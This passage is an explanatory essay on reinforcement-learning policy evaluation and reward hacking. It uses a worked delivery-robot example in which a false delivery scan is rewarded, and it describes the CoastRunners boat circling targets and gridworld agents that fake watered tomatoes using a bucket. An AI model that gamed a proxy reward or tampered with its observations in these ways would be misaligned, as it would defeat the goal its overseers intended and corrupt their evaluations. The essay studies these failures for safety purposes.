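# Judging a proxy reward by the value of a fixed policy

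## What are policy evaluation, proxy rewards and reward hacking?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Its uses include competitive games, robotics, autonomous driving, healthcare and the fine-tuning of large language models (Chen, Chi and colleagues, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

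Policy evaluation means working out how much reward a fixed policy, or rule for acting, collects. The result depends on the reward function as much as on the policy, and the reward function rarely captures exactly what people want. Usually it is a proxy reward, a stand-in that somebody wrote down or a computer learned from examples. An evaluation can therefore measure the proxy reward accurately without showing how well the policy achieves the real goal. Reward hacking happens when training increases the proxy reward but makes performance on the real goal worse.

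### States, policies and returns

Textbooks model the problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probabilities of the next state for each state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r(s,a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next-state probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action. A policy, π, gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s.

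In a toy example, a delivery robot faces the same situation at every step, a parcel waiting at a depot, so there is only one state and every action leads back to it. The robot can deliver the parcel carefully (reward 1), deliver it hastily (reward 0.5), or scan it as delivered without delivering it (reward −1). Policy P0 delivers carefully with probability 0.6 and hastily with probability 0.4, and never scans falsely. Its average reward per step is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

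The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

For the robot, γ is 0.9, so a reward counts in full now, 0.9 as much one step later, and about 0.35 as much ten steps later. Discounting favors early reward and keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. For example, a robot that earned 1 at every step forever would have a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

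### Value and how to compute it

The value of a policy in a state, Vπ(s), is the expected return when the agent starts in s and follows π from then on. The Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman, splits the return into the first reward and everything after it. Everything after it is itself a return, starting from the next state and shrunk by γ. Hence:

Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · ( r(s,a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) · Vπ(s′) )

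Here P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Each state has one equation, linear in the unknown values, and the system has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. For the robot under P0, the system reduces to V = 0.8 + 0.9V, which gives V = 8.

Large problems call for a different method of finding the same answer. It starts from any guess and repeatedly substitutes the current estimate into the right-hand side of the equation to get the next one. With a starting guess of 0, the estimate of the robot's value becomes 0.8, then 1.52, then 2.168, and the error shrinks by a tenth in each round.

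All of this requires the transition probabilities, which are usually unknown outside toy problems. Monte Carlo estimation avoids the need for them by running the policy many times, adding up the discounted rewards of each run and averaging the totals. Under P0 the return of a single run has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of about 0.56, so the average of 100 runs is typically within about 0.06 of the true value. Each run has to stop somewhere, and stopping after 50 steps lowers the estimate by about 0.04. Temporal-difference learning does not need complete runs. After every step it moves the estimate for the current state a little towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimate for the next state.

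When running the policy is too expensive or dangerous, engineers have to evaluate it from logs that other policies produced. Chen and colleagues note that these offline data may cover too little, and that their distribution may not match the behaviour of the policy being evaluated. More and better data can reduce the resulting errors, but won't correct an error in the reward function, because every run adds up the same wrong rewards.

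### The occupancy measure

The value can also take a form that separates the behaviour of the policy from the rewards attached to that behaviour. The occupancy measure dπ(s,a) is the discounted share of time that policy π spends taking action a in state s:

dπ(s,a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as the relative frequency of each state-action pair, with later visits discounted more. The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. Without this factor, they add up to 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), as *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves in an appendix.

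The link to value takes a few lines. The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all states and actions, of Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) times r(s,a). Multiply that by γᵗ, add up over all t, and swap the order of the two sums. Everything that multiplies r(s,a) then collects into a single number, which is the occupancy apart from the factor 1 − γ. So:

(1 − γ) · Vπ = Σₛ,ₐ dπ(s,a) · r(s,a)

Vπ without a state in brackets is the value averaged over starting states. The left side of the equation is the normalised value, which equals the average of the reward function weighted by the occupancies. *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics* (2026) gives the same identity for rewards that also depend on the next state. Some papers drop the normalising factor. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses "discounted visit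 counts", which are the occupancies divided by 1 − γ, so the value is the sum of each reward times its count.

Because the robot has only one state, its occupancies under P0 are just the action probabilities, 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The weighted average is 0.8, and dividing by 0.1 gives 8 again. In general, occupancy gives more weight to the early part of a run. A robot that delivered carefully for ten steps and hastily from then on would have 0.65 of its occupancy on careful delivery, even though the share of careful deliveries would approach zero as the run continued.

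### Evaluation and optimisation

Policy evaluation estimates the value of a fixed policy, while policy optimisation changes the policy to raise its value. Chen and colleagues measure error in evaluation as the distance between the estimated and actual value functions, often in the state where that distance is largest. For optimisation, they measure the gap in value between the learned policy and the target policy.

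Many algorithms alternate between the two. Policy iteration first evaluates the current policy, then checks in each state whether departing from it for one action would increase the value. Suppose the robot follows P0 and the rewards are 1, 0.5 and −1. One careful delivery followed by P0 is worth 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, one hasty delivery is worth 7.7, and one false scan is worth 6.2. Careful delivery is worth the most, so the next policy always delivers carefully. That policy has a value of 10, and a second round does not improve it.

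*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* explains that, in a finite problem, the occupancies that policies can reach form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, and that one can find an optimal policy by looking for the point in it with the highest return. The robot's polytope is a triangle with one corner for each action. P0 sits on the edge between careful and hasty delivery, and evaluating it means taking the weighted average at that point. Optimisation moves the point to find the highest average, and because the average is linear in the occupancies, at least one corner always attains it.

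In practice, training is seldom guaranteed to find the policy with the highest reward. Skalse and colleagues therefore use "optimising" to mean any search process, such as stochastic gradient descent, that tends to move towards policies with higher reward, whether or not it reaches a maximum.

### True reward, proxy reward and regret

The true reward is the reward function that would express the intended goal exactly. It is usually unavailable, since nobody has a formula for driving well or giving a helpful answer. The proxy reward is the written or learned function that training or evaluation uses in its place. For example, a game score can be a proxy for playing well, and a click count can be a proxy for interest.

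A reward model is a proxy reward, usually a neural network, learned from human or other judgements. Developers commonly show people two answers to the same request and train the network to give the higher score to the answer they picked. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for fine-tuning chatbots, then uses the network's score as the reward. Here the language model is the policy, the conversation so far is the state, and the reply can count as the action.

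When there are two reward functions, a value is ambiguous unless we specify which one it refers to. Regret always refers to the true reward function and is the amount by which a policy's true value falls short of the best achievable true value. If 1, 0.5 and −1 are the robot's true rewards, the best achievable value is 10 and P0 has a regret of 2. In online learning, Chen and colleagues define a related quantity, cumulative regret, as the reward that a learning algorithm forgoes over time compared with an optimal policy. It describes a whole period of learning, during which the policy may keep changing, rather than a single fixed policy.

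### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Concern about proxies predates machine learning. In a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, the British economist Charles Goodhart warned that a regularity found in past data tends to break down when someone uses it "for control purposes". His warning was about intervention: a regularity can hold while people only observe it, then fail once they act on it. The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", appeared in a 1997 paper on British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. The idea is named after Goodhart, though he was probably not the first to have it. Versions of Campbell's law, a similar warning about social indicators, date from 1969.

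OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a standard example of reward hacking in reinforcement learning. The company trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which most people would take the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than directly for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the boat raced. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it circled, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

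The points were counted correctly, and an evaluation by score would have ranked the boat above the humans. DeepMind (2020) treats this as a case of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent smaller rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Such rewards can change which policy is optimal unless they are "potential-based", a form in which the extra rewards cancel out over a run, so circling brings no net gain. The rewards for targets did not have that form, and circling became the optimal policy. OpenAI's account differs slightly, in that the points for targets were the score itself rather than an addition to a racing reward.

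Informally, reward hacking means optimising a proxy reward in a way that gives poor true reward. Skalse and colleagues list the boat with other examples, including an evolved electronic circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of producing its own oscillation, and universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective. Skalse and colleagues base their formal definition on how two reward functions rank pairs of policies, while *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) bases its definition on a reference distribution of behaviour.

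The delivery robot can go wrong in the same way as the boat, with simpler numbers. Suppose the company running it cannot observe the true rewards and computes a proxy from the scanner log. The proxy equals the true reward for real deliveries, whether careful or hasty. A false scan takes no time and produces no report of a damaged parcel, so it earns a proxy reward of 2.

| Action | True reward | Proxy reward | Probability under P0 |
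|---|---|---|---|
| Careful delivery | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Hasty delivery | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| False delivery scan | −1 | 2 | 0 |

P0 never scans falsely, so the bottom row has no weight in its average. P0's average reward is 0.8 and its value is 8 under both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that scans falsely at every step has a value of 2/0.1 = 20 under the proxy, twice what careful delivery can earn. Its true value is −10, so its regret is 20. One round of policy iteration on the proxy turns P0 into this policy, because a single false scan followed by P0 is worth 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.2, while a careful delivery followed by P0 is worth 8.2.

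## What does the value of one policy reveal about a reward function?

For the delivery robot, the scanner proxy and the true reward both give P0 a value of 8, although they differ by 3 on false scans. More runs of P0 would only confirm the 8. We need to know which other reward functions would give P0 the same value, and we can work that out easily from the link between value and occupancy.

### One value is one equation

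Suppose an evaluator knows how P0 behaves but none of the rewards, and learns only that P0 has a value of 8. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns the value into an average reward, so:

0.6 · r(careful) + 0.4 · r(hasty) + 0 · r(false scan) = 0.8

This is one linear equation with three unknowns. The true rewards 1, 0.5 and −1 solve it, but so do 0.8, 0.8 and 1,000. Another solution is 0.5, 1.25 and −1, which rewards hasty delivery more than careful delivery. The false scan has an occupancy of 0, so its reward can be anything. Both kinds of delivery occur, but an error in the reward for one can cancel an error in the other.

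The same limit applies in every finite problem. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 unknown rewards, and the value of one policy gives only one equation.

The policy's proxy value minus its true value equals the proxy's average error, weighted by the policy's occupancy and divided by 1 − γ. A gap of zero can mean either that the proxy is right about everything the policy does or that its errors cancel out.

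Outside knowledge narrows the possibilities a little. For example, if no reward can exceed 1, careful delivery must earn at least 0.67 and hasty delivery at least 0.5 for the average to reach 0.8. This sets no lower limit on the reward for the false scan.

An evaluator can also learn more from the records of individual runs than from their average alone. Suppose one run had discounted counts of 7 careful and 3 hasty deliveries and a return of 8.5, while another had 5 of each and a return of 7.5. The only rewards that fit both runs are 1 for a careful delivery and 0.5 for a hasty one. But P0 never produces a run with a false scan, so no number of its records can determine the third reward.

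### Values at every state

So far the value has been an average over starting states. An evaluator might instead know Vπ(s) for each state separately. If the policy is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state, the Bellman equation becomes V = R + γPV. Here V and R list the values and rewards state by state, and the matrix P holds the transition probabilities under the policy. Rearranging, with I for the identity matrix:

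R = (I − γP)V

The reward a policy earns in a state is the value of that state minus the discounted expected value of the next. Suppose the robot also has a second state, a charging dock, and its policy is to deliver at the depot, which takes it to the dock, and charge at the dock, which takes it back. If the value is 10 at the depot and 9 at the dock, and the discount factor is 0.9, a delivery earns 10 − 0.9 × 9 = 1.9 and charging earns 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. The values determine these two rewards but not the reward for a false scan at the depot, which appears in neither equation.

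We learn less from a policy that mixes actions, because each state's equation gives only the average reward of the mixture. The original robot has only one state, so knowing P0's value at every state adds nothing to the 8 we already had.

All this assumes that the reward depends on the action. The lecture notes *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* use a reward that depends only on the state, so the reward vector is the same for every policy. The state values of one policy would then determine the whole reward function, since each state has only one unknown reward. A state-only reward is a strong assumption for the robot, because a careful delivery and a false scan both start at the depot and would earn the same reward there unless the state also recorded what happened to the parcel.

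Inverse reinforcement learning, the subject of those notes, tries to infer rewards from behaviour instead of values. Knowing that a policy is optimal gives inequalities rather than equations, since its value must be at least as high as that of every other policy. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all these inequalities. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) repeat the old observation that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. They address this for problems with entropy regularisation (a bonus for acting unpredictably) by using demonstrations under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

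*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned a reward that ranks A first and C above B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred outcome.

### Action values

To recover the missing rewards, the evaluator needs to know what would happen if the policy did something else. The action value, or Q-value, Qπ(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on:

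Qπ(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) · Vπ(s′)

The policy-iteration step for the robot already used these numbers:

| First action, followed by P0 | Q-value under the true reward | Q-value under the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Careful delivery | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Hasty delivery | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| False delivery scan | 6.2 | 9.2 |

Averaging either column with P0's probabilities gives 0.6 × 8.2 + 0.4 × 7.7 = 8, because P0 gives the bottom row zero probability. Policy iteration instead picks the largest entry in each column, so the two reward functions lead to completely different next policies even though they give P0 the same value.

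An evaluator who knows the transition probabilities can also recover every reward from the Q-values. The state values are averages of the Q-values under the policy, so the evaluator can compute the discounted expected value of the next state and subtract it from each Q-value. For the robot, the discounted value is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and subtracting it from the bottom row gives −1 for the true reward and 2 for the proxy.

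Q-values don't fully determine a reward that depends on the next state as well as on the action. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that the Q-function of any policy determines the reward up to what they call S′-redistribution, meaning any change that preserves the expected reward of each action in each state. Suppose that hasty delivery leads to a complaint half the time. A reward of 1 without a complaint and 0 with one then gives the same Q-values as a flat 0.5. The difference matters only if the complaint rate changes. If it rose to nine in ten, the first reward would average 0.1 and the second would still be 0.5.

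Q-values are harder to estimate than to define. The textbook chapter *Monte Carlo Methods* describes the direct approach of averaging sampled returns for each state-action pair. Under P0, the false scan has no sampled returns to average. *Exploration and Exploitation*, a section of another textbook, gives the general rule that an agent gets good estimates only for the states and actions it has tried many times.

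The company can use the proxy's formula to calculate what a false scan would earn without moving the robot. The true Q-value is harder to find, because someone has to let the robot scan a parcel falsely, or simulate it, and then find out what happened to the parcel. A single trial would be enough, since the proxy return and the true return of that run would differ by exactly 3. In a larger problem, the difficulty is choosing which of the thousands of actions the policy never takes to test.

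The trial should also not change the rest of the run. If the robot makes one false scan and then returns to P0, the result is an estimate of P0's Q-value. If it scans falsely at random on 5 percent of all steps, it is following a new policy, with a true value of 7.1 and a proxy value of 8.6. Finding those values would be useful, but it would not be an evaluation of P0.

### Potential-based shaping

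A proxy can also look terrible and be perfectly good. Two reward functions may give a policy wildly different values while agreeing about which of any two policies is better. The standard case comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, who asked which changes to a reward function preserve the optimal policy. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does. So does potential-based shaping, in which a designer picks a function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and adds this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

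γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

States near the goal usually get a higher potential, and the bonus is safe because it is a difference in potential. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper, illustrates this with an undiscounted bicycle problem in which every step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If each step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3 and steps away from it have no penalty, one step forward and one step back are worth +1 together, so the agent can get more reward by going round in circles than by reaching the goal. With potentials, the step back loses the 3 again and the loop is worth −2, as it was before the bonus. Klassen also quotes a real case, a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

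With discounting, the first step of a run adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). Each intermediate potential is added in one step and subtracted in the next, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains, as Gleave and colleagues note. The first term shrinks to zero as the run goes on, and the second depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't affect. So in any state s, every policy's value and all its Q-values fall by Φ(s), which leaves the order of the Q-values unchanged.

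Giving the robot's only state a potential of 50 adds 0.9 × 50 − 50 = −5 to the reward at every step, which lowers the value of every policy by 50. P0's value drops from 8 to −42, that of always delivering carefully from 10 to −40, and that of always scanning falsely from −10 to −60. An evaluator who expected P0 to have a value of 8 might well reject this proxy, even though the ranking of the policies is unchanged.

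In a problem with one state, shaping can only add a constant to all the rewards, but even that is enough to do a lot of damage to the meaning of a single value:

| Reward function | Careful | Hasty | False scan | Value of P0 | Ranking of policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 8 | Correct |
| True reward shaped by a potential of 50 | −4 | −4.5 | −6 | −42 | Correct |
| Scanner proxy | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | False scanning comes first |
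| True reward with its sign reversed, plus 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 8 | Exactly backwards |

The proxy in the last row is the worst possible, yet its value for P0 matches the true value exactly. The proxy in the second row is as good as the true reward, but its value for P0 is off by 50. So we can't tell whether a proxy is good or bad by checking whether the two values are equal. Adding a suitable constant to the reward can give P0 any value, whether the proxy ranks policies correctly or in reverse. Without independent knowledge of where zero lies on the reward scale, the value of one policy gives no information about how the reward function ranks policies.

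With more states, the potential can differ between states, and the rewards can change greatly. In the version with a charging dock, potentials of −10 at the depot and −9 at the dock would double both state values, while potentials of 10 and 9 would make both state values and both rewards the policy collects equal to 0. Klassen points out that using the optimal values as potentials makes all the optimal values zero, which would make learning easy, though the designer would have to know those values already, leaving little to learn.

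One way to avoid the problem is to subtract the state value from the Q-value. The result is the advantage, the gain or loss from departing from the policy for one action. Shaping lowers the Q-value and the state value by the same amount, so it doesn't change the advantage. Under the true reward, P0's advantages are 0.2 for careful delivery, −0.3 for hasty delivery and −1.8 for a false scan. The proxy clearly differs from the true reward on the false scan, which it gives an advantage of 1.2.

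*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the advantage function of any policy determines the reward up to shaping and S′-redistribution. Neither changes the order of policies in a fixed environment, so a complete set of advantages for one policy is enough to rank all the others. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses the same subtraction to build distances between reward functions that are unaffected by shaping. But a complete set of advantages requires the true rewards of the untried actions, as the Q-values did.

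Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other addition to the reward can change the optimal policy unless one makes further assumptions about the problem. The online notes *Reward Shaping* add that their proof relied on a condition on the transition probabilities, and that Jenner and colleagues weakened this condition in 2022. The converse is about what could happen in some environment, so other changes may not alter the optimal policy in a particular one. For instance, lowering the true reward for a false scan from −1 to −2 isn't shaping, but the robot should still deliver every parcel carefully.

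### How many policies would be enough?

If the value of one policy reveals too little about the reward function, an evaluator could measure the values of several policies. The number needed depends on how many independent ways the policies' occupancies can differ.

There are |S|·|A| occupancies, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. They cannot vary freely, because the time spent in a state has to match the time the agent starts there plus the time it arrives there from elsewhere. With μ(s) for the probability of starting in s, each state therefore has to satisfy:

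Σₐ dπ(s,a) = (1 − γ) · μ(s) + γ · Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s|s′,a′) · dπ(s′,a′)

That makes |S| constraints, which leaves |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, as *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states for the space containing the occupancies. Skalse and colleagues prove as a lemma in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that the occupancies of different policies vary in all of these dimensions when the agent can reach every state.

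A policy's value is linear in its occupancies. Determining a linear function takes one more point than there are dimensions, so it takes two points on a line and three on a plane. The values of |S|(|A| − 1) + 1 policies therefore determine the value of every policy, provided their occupancies are affinely independent, meaning that none of them lies in the flat space through the others. With 10 states and 4 actions, this requires 31 policies, and the robot example requires 3.

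Here is how it works for the robot. P0 has a true value of 8 and always delivering carefully has a value of 10. As a third policy take P1, which delivers carefully with probability 0.6, delivers hastily with probability 0.3 and scans falsely with probability 0.1. Its true value is 6.5. The occupancies of the policy that always scans falsely equal 10 times those of P1, minus 7.5 times those of P0, minus 1.5 times those of careful delivery. Its value must be the same combination:

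10 × 6.5 − 7.5 × 8 − 1.5 × 10 = −10

This is correct and did not require running the policy. With the proxy, P1 has a value of 9.5 and the same sum gives 20, which is also correct.

The choice of policies matters as much as their number. If the third policy had always delivered hastily, all three would have lain on the edge of the triangle where there are no false scans. The proxy and true rewards would have agreed for all three, and for any other policy on that edge. P1 does contain false scans, but so few that the calculation has to multiply its value by 10. An error of 0.1 in measuring P1's value therefore becomes an error of 1 in the prediction.

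A full set of values does not always determine the rewards. In the problem with 10 states and 4 actions, 31 values leave 9 of the 40 unknowns undetermined. The rewards can still differ by shaping with potentials that average zero over the starting states, which is harmless because it changes no policy's value. For the robot, the three values determine all three rewards.

Large environments require an impractical number of policies. The random test problems in *STARC*, which have 32 states and 4 actions, would need 97. A grid of 100 by 100 squares with 4 moves needs 30,001. A language model that picks from 50,000 word fragments has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-fragment replies, and each can count as an action. When states are continuous, no finite number of policies is enough in general. Measuring each policy's true value also takes many runs, which somebody has to judge by the real goal rather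 than the proxy, and some of the policies have to do the harmful things that the evaluation is meant to prevent.

Two shortcuts reduce the work. If people can judge each action separately instead of whole runs, a single policy is enough, but it has to try every action in every state. Alternatively, the evaluator can assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of, say, 20 known features, such as delivery time and damage. Then 20 suitably different policies are enough, however many states there are. But a list of features drawn up from the scanner log would leave out whether the parcel had arrived, and testing the 20 policies would not reveal the omission. Choosing test policies that take suspicious-looking actions requires even less work, but somebody has to suspect those actions first.

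## How can a policy score well on a proxy and fail the intended goal?

The gap between a policy's proxy value and its true value depends on how wrong the proxy is about each action and on how often the policy takes that action. We can write this error identity as:

(1 − γ) · (Vπ under the proxy − Vπ under the true reward) = Σₛ,ₐ dπ(s,a) · e(s,a)

Here e(s,a) is the error, the proxy reward minus the true reward for taking action a in state s. The comparison only makes sense if both rewards use the same scale, since potential-based shaping can create large but harmless errors. It doesn't matter whether a person wrote the policy by hand or an algorithm trained it on this proxy or on something else.

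### Errors can cancel, be rare or dominate

Suppose the company stops using the scanner log and credits the robot with 0.8 for every delivery, careful or hasty. That is 0.2 too little for a careful delivery and 0.3 too much for a hasty one. Under P0 the average error is 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0, so the proxy evaluates P0 correctly, with an average reward of 0.8 and a value of 8. But the errors cancel only when 60% of deliveries are careful. If the robot starts to deliver hastily every time, its true value drops to 5 while its proxy value stays at 8.

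In the earlier scanner example, P1 made a false scan one time in ten. From here on, it delivers carefully with probability 0.60, delivers hastily with probability 0.39 and scans falsely with probability 0.01. Its average reward is 0.815 under the scanner proxy and 0.785 under the true reward. The difference of 0.03 is the proxy's error of 3 on a false scan times the 0.01 probability of one. P1's value is 8.15 under the proxy and 7.85 under the true reward, so it ranks above P0 under the proxy but below P0 under the true reward.

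An inspector who follows P1 for 100 deliveries and checks every parcel has a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing no false scans. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, the inspector would have to check about 300 deliveries. Someone who checks only the proxy's arithmetic will find nothing wrong.

Rare errors are tolerable when they are also small. If the proxy is wrong only on a certain set of actions, and by at most E, the policy's proxy and true values differ by at most E times its occupancy on that set, divided by 1 − γ. For P1 this bound is 3 × 0.01/0.1 = 0.3, which is the actual gap. But suppose some parcels contain medicine, and the true reward for a false scan is −100 on average. P1's true value is then about −2, while its proxy value is still 8.15 and the inspector still has a 37 percent chance of seeing no false scan.

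Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers usually imagine some distribution of behaviour and write a reward that works for it. This gives us reason to expect errors in situations the usual policy seldom reaches. In their traffic example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive the way they normally do, but it may be off by any amount for actions that normal driving rarely or never includes.

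When a policy spends much of its time where the proxy is wrong, the error can outweigh everything else the policy does. A robot that delivers carefully half the time and scans falsely the other half has a proxy value of 15 and a true value of 0. The boat circling in the CoastRunners lagoon also spent much of its time where the proxy was wrong. Training on a proxy tends to move policies towards the actions it rewards too highly, but a policy can also favour those actions by accident, or because someone designed it for a different purpose.

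### Leaving out part of the goal

Many proxies are wrong because they leave out something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this in a model where a person cares about L attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy that includes fewer than L of them. More of each attribute is better, but resources are limited, so eventually increasing one means reducing another.

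One example is a system that recommends online content and has four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

Suppose the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, and none of the four attributes can go below 0. The best possible system has 5 of each attribute, for a true utility of 20 and a proxy score of 10. A system that puts all its resources into revenue and engagement has about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, so its true utility and proxy score are both about 14.1. This system scores higher on the proxy than the best possible system, even though its true utility is lower.

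The proxy's value is exactly right for the worse system and off by 10 for the better one, because the proxy leaves out diversity and well-being, and the worse system provides neither.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a robot keeps raising a proxy that omits some attributes, and the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise the proxy further. This may be harmless if the lowest level is tolerable.

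The main theorem gives conditions under which it is not harmless. These are its assumptions:

- The true utility and the resource constraint are continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute.
- The proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it mentions.
- The robot eventually pushes the proxy to its upper limit, or past any limit if it has none.
- For every level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a compact set. Loosely, changing the world too much in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

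Under these assumptions, true utility eventually falls below any given level, however low, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The required drop depends on the level. Diminishing returns are the typical way to satisfy the compactness condition, which the theorem requires. If the condition fails, there is some incomplete proxy that a robot can push to its limit while true utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

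The harm in the recommender example is less severe than in the theorem. A sum of squares increases with an attribute only while that attribute is positive, so the system gains nothing by pushing diversity below 0, and the damage stops at 14.1. The damage has no such limit if the robot can always raise the proxy a little more by further reducing the attributes it omits.

The theorem is a warning about further optimization of the proxy, and it doesn't establish whether a fixed policy already fails the intended goal. In the recommender example, true utility at first rises with the proxy, then levels off and falls. Someone evaluating a policy during the early phase would find that the proxy seemed to work.

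Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose two remedies. If the robot can hold every omitted attribute at its starting level, a suitable proxy tracks true utility exactly. If the robot at least wastes nothing, a person can keep making progress by putting the attributes that currently matter most into the proxy and revising it before the robot has moved too far. Without either restriction, switching the robot off immediately gives the best guarantee. The first remedy requires engineers to protect attributes they may never have listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is hard.

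### Measuring something easier

The designer may instead have the right goal in mind but measure something more convenient. For example, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, October 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programs are meant for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicts how much each patient's care will cost.

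Choosing patients by their score is a fixed policy, and cost is the proxy for need, although this is prediction rather than reinforcement learning. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the program if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the program would help. The main sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

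At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3 percent. Yet the algorithm accurately predicted costs, as it was built to do, for both groups, according to *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study. The problem was that the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients because access to care is unequal.

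This is hard to see in the averages for the whole sample. Black patients cost more per year than White patients, $8,442 against $7,540, and their average score was slightly higher, at the 52nd percentile against the 50th. But they also had more active chronic illnesses, an average of 1.9 against 1.2. That works out to roughly $4,400 of care per illness for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients.

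To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until no difference in health was left to correct. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those getting extra help rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, though a much closer one. Need is itself a proxy for benefit, since health systems assume that the sickest patients will benefit most from the program, which isn't always true. The study shows that a very accurate prediction of cost can still have a large, systematic error about illness, though it doesn't establish who would benefit most.

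### Trusting a false observation

A reward can also target the right quantity but measure it incorrectly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example in which an agent moves around a grid and waters tomato plants by stepping on them. At every step, each plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out. The agent's reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. When the agent walks into a cell containing a bucket, all the tomatoes look watered, whether or not they are.

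A second score, hidden from the agent, counts the tomatoes that are actually watered. Leike and colleagues call this score the performance function, and it serves as the true reward. Having both scores makes the gridworld useful for studying proxies, because the proxy's error can be computed at every step.

Suppose the agent waters every tomato and then stays in the bucket cell for good. At first the error is zero, because all the tomatoes are as wet as they look. After 23 steps about half of them have dried out, and after 100 steps about 95 percent have. On average over those 100 steps, only about a third of the tomatoes are watered, while the reward counts all of them as watered. A short test would therefore make this policy look much better than it is.

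Leike and colleagues trained agents with the reinforcement learning algorithms A2C and Rainbow. Both agents learned to collect high reward by altering what they observed, but did badly on the performance function. The researchers acknowledge the objection that this is unfair to the agent, asking how it is supposed to know that the bucket isn't a device like an automatic sprinkler. The agent can't tell from the reward alone. Leike and colleagues kept the problem as it was because they expect similar situations in real applications where safety matters.

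More recently, Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave a text version of the same grid to four language models. They did not train the models on it, so this was an evaluation of four fixed policies. Each model played 100 episodes of at most 50 steps:

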